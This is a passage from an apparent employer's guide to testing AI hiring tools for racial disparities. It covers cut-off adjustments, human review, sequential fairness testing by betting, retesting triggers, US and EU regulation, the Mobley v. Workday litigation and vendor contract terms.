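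The employer could lower the cut-off. If the gap in its applicants' scores is real, it would have to pass about 72% of White applicants instead of 50% to bring the expected ratio up to 0.80. The tool would then move about 131 of the 190 applicants forward instead of 89, and the recruiters might not have time for the extra 42. The new cut-off must apply to everyone, because Title VII forbids employers from using different cut-offs for different races.

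Limiting the tool to positions with good results makes sense if each position has enough applicants. With few applicants, the employer would mostly be choosing positions where the results were good by chance.

Human review is more practical here. The tool rejected 101 people, and a recruiter could read their applications in about 17 hours, at ten minutes each. The recruiter should read every rejected application, whatever the applicant's race, without seeing the score. The employer should also record the tool's original recommendations, which it will need for the next test.

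Stopping use of the tool is the safest choice only if the replacement is better. Recruiters reading CVs also have selection rates, which the employer may never have calculated.

On this evidence, the employer could reasonably keep the tool, review everyone it rejects and ask the vendor for position-level results. It should plan to test again once it has about 110 Black and 400 White applicants, a little under three times as many as now. A sample that size would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.70.

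### What each mistake costs

A false alarm makes the employer spend time or money on a problem that doesn't exist. If the employer misses a real disparity, the tool keeps turning away a larger share of Black applicants in each round of hiring. If the true selection rates are 50% for White applicants and 35% for Black applicants, six fewer of every 40 Black applicants move forward than would at the White rate.

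The employer can weigh the two mistakes with a simple rule. A precaution is worth taking if

chance of a real disparity > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed disparity)

If the employer considers a missed disparity four times as bad as 17 hours of unnecessary reading, it should review rejected applicants when the chance of a real disparity is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the true ratio is below 0.80 was 53%, or 28% if employers don't differ at all, so the review is worthwhile in both cases. If the employer considers abandoning the tool needlessly twice as bad as missing a disparity until the next test, the threshold for abandoning it is 67%, and the evidence doesn't justify that unless employers vary a great deal.

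These costs are matters of judgement, and the rule assumes that the precaution works. It still shows why an employer shouldn't use one significance threshold for every decision, because weak evidence can justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one.

The employer's calculation also leaves out the harm at the vendor's other customers, such as the shortfall of about 40,000 applications in the pymetrics data.

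### Events that call for a new test

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a new prompt for a general-purpose model | Run past applications through both versions, and compare the decisions by group |
| New type of position | Start a separate count, and ask the vendor for results from similar jobs |
| New recruiting channel, such as a referral scheme or job board | Compare applicants' histories within each group before and after |
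| Changed cut-off, or many more applicants per place | Recalculate the ratio from stored scores |

The employer can run the first and last checks before the change affects anyone. If a new version reverses the decisions for 12 of the 190 past applicants, and 9 of the 12 are new rejections of Black applicants, the employer should find out why before switching. Even without such a change, an annual test is sensible because the applicant pool shifts gradually.

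### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The more often an employer tests a tool, the more likely it is to get a significant result by chance. If the tool has no gap and the employer retests all the data collected so far after each equal-sized batch of applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% with one test to about 8% with two, 14% with five and 25% with twenty, the number an employer would run by testing every quarter for five years.

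Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows any number of looks. It works like a series of bets that the tool favours one group. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one White and one Black:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (White result − Black result))

A result is 1 if the tool selects the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor must choose the stake before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.3, wealth rises by 30% if the tool selects only the White applicant, falls by 30% if it selects only the Black applicant, and otherwise stays the same.

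If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the bets make no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 5% chance that wealth ever reaches 20, no matter how many times the analyst checks. The analyst can therefore check after every pair and report a gap as soon as wealth reaches 20.

Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 35%, and each batch of 40 pairs turns out exactly as expected:

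| Pairs so far | Only the White applicant selected | Only the Black applicant selected | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 26 | 14 | 6.2 |
| 120 | 39 | 21 | 15.5 |
| 160 | 52 | 28 | 38.7 |

Wealth passes 20 in the fourth batch. Real results would be more erratic, and 0.3 is the best stake for this gap. Chugg and colleagues' method learns the stake from earlier pairs, so it usually takes longer to reach 20. When one group is larger, the method can avoid wasting data by comparing group averages, for example one Black applicant with the average of the four White applicants who applied at about the same time.

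Small gaps take much longer to detect, because detecting a gap half as large requires at least four times as many applicants. The method can also be set to ignore gaps below a chosen size, but this increases the number of applicants needed. If the true gap is 15 percentage points and the employer tolerates 10, detecting it requires roughly nine times as many applicants as it would with no tolerance.

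Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the conventional tests sometimes detected a gap sooner, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Halving the threshold at each test (2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on) usually controlled false alarms, but the conventional tests then detected gaps more slowly than the betting test. The betting test also kept its false-alarm rate under control when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

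After a long period without a gap, wealth may be well below 1, so a new gap would take longer to trigger an alarm. An employer can restart the test with wealth at 1 when the vendor releases a new version, but each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

Continuous monitoring suits a vendor or a large employer. With 40 Black applicants a year, the employer in the example would do better to plan three tests with a Bonferroni correction, which sets the significance threshold for each at about 1.7%.

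### Who must do the checking

New York City requires an audit, but the laws below mostly leave employers to decide whether to measure selection rates. An employer can still be liable under these laws for a disparity it never looked for.

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools. They make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, including how recent it was and how the employer responded, but they don't require an audit. Employers must also keep the tools' data for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) notes that an employer can't escape liability by arguing that AI made the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027,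 for businesses covered by the state's privacy law.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, banned the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and required employers to give notice that they use AI. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, so employers must decide for themselves how to give that notice.

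In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, from January 1, 2027, vendors must give employers a tool's known limitations, instructions for monitoring it and notice of material updates. Employers must tell applicants about the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its output. A general-purpose model's developer is generally exempt if it doesn't know that someone has built its model into a hiring tool.

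The start date is not completely certain. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The attorney general's October draft rules kept the January date, which the US Chamber of Commerce opposed. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but this promise isn't binding, as Crenshaw (2026) points out for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

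The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk and divides responsibility between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", the employer. The provider must check its data for bias and take account of the setting where customers will use the tool. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool can become a provider.

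These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as recruitment. An employer should check the Official Journal for the start date.

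### The Workday litigation

The main American case on a vendor's own liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to continue. At that stage she had to assume that his allegations were true. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She gave the example of a tool that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers could be held liable, nobody would be responsible for this intentional discrimination,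 because the employers wouldn't know about it. Lin also wrote that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin ruled in June 2026 that California law could apply to Workday even for applicants and jobs outside the state. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

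The two sides now disagree about pooling. When Lin provisionally let older applicants sue together in May 2025, she reasoned that the system's effect on them was "susceptible to common proof" across employers, according to MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025). Workday argued the opposite in filings of November 10, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argued that each customer switches on and configures the features, so whether Workday acted as an employer's agent must be judged job by job. Workday also argued that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data don't include it.

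The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether the company's tools discriminate or whether it acted as an agent. Whether or not Workday's argument about configuration defeats the class action, it is a good reason for any employer to want results for its own set-up.

### What the contract should secure

| Term | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| Position-level results | Regular counts by group for the employer's own positions, and anonymised counts for other customers |
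| Version notices | Advance notice of changes to the model or its default settings, with a version number |
| Exportable scores | Score, recommendation, version, cut-off and date for every applicant, including those rejected |
| Right to test | Permission to run past and altered applications, and to use an outside analyst |

Colorado's definition of a "material update" is a useful model for the second term because it includes changes to default settings and model parameters that are likely to affect results. But the law requires notice only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change. The contract should give the employer enough notice to run both versions on past applications, and ideally let it keep the old version until that test is finished.

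Exportable scores let the employer recalculate its ratio at any cut-off. The employer still needs the decisions themselves, because average scores can differ when selection rates don't. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also distinguishes an exact test of the decisions from tests based on richer outputs, which it treats as substitutes. The employer should also be able to export its records after the contract ends, because a rejected applicant may still sue.

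A vendor's promise to cover the employer's legal costs gives the employer only limited protection. According to Seyfarth, from January Colorado will void contract terms that shield either company from liability for its own discrimination, and courts there will divide liability by relative fault. Good test records will help an employer show that it was not at fault.

Most employers cannot negotiate such terms with the developer of a general-purpose model, but they can choose a fixed model version if the developer offers one, save every prompt and output, and repeat their tests before moving to the next version.
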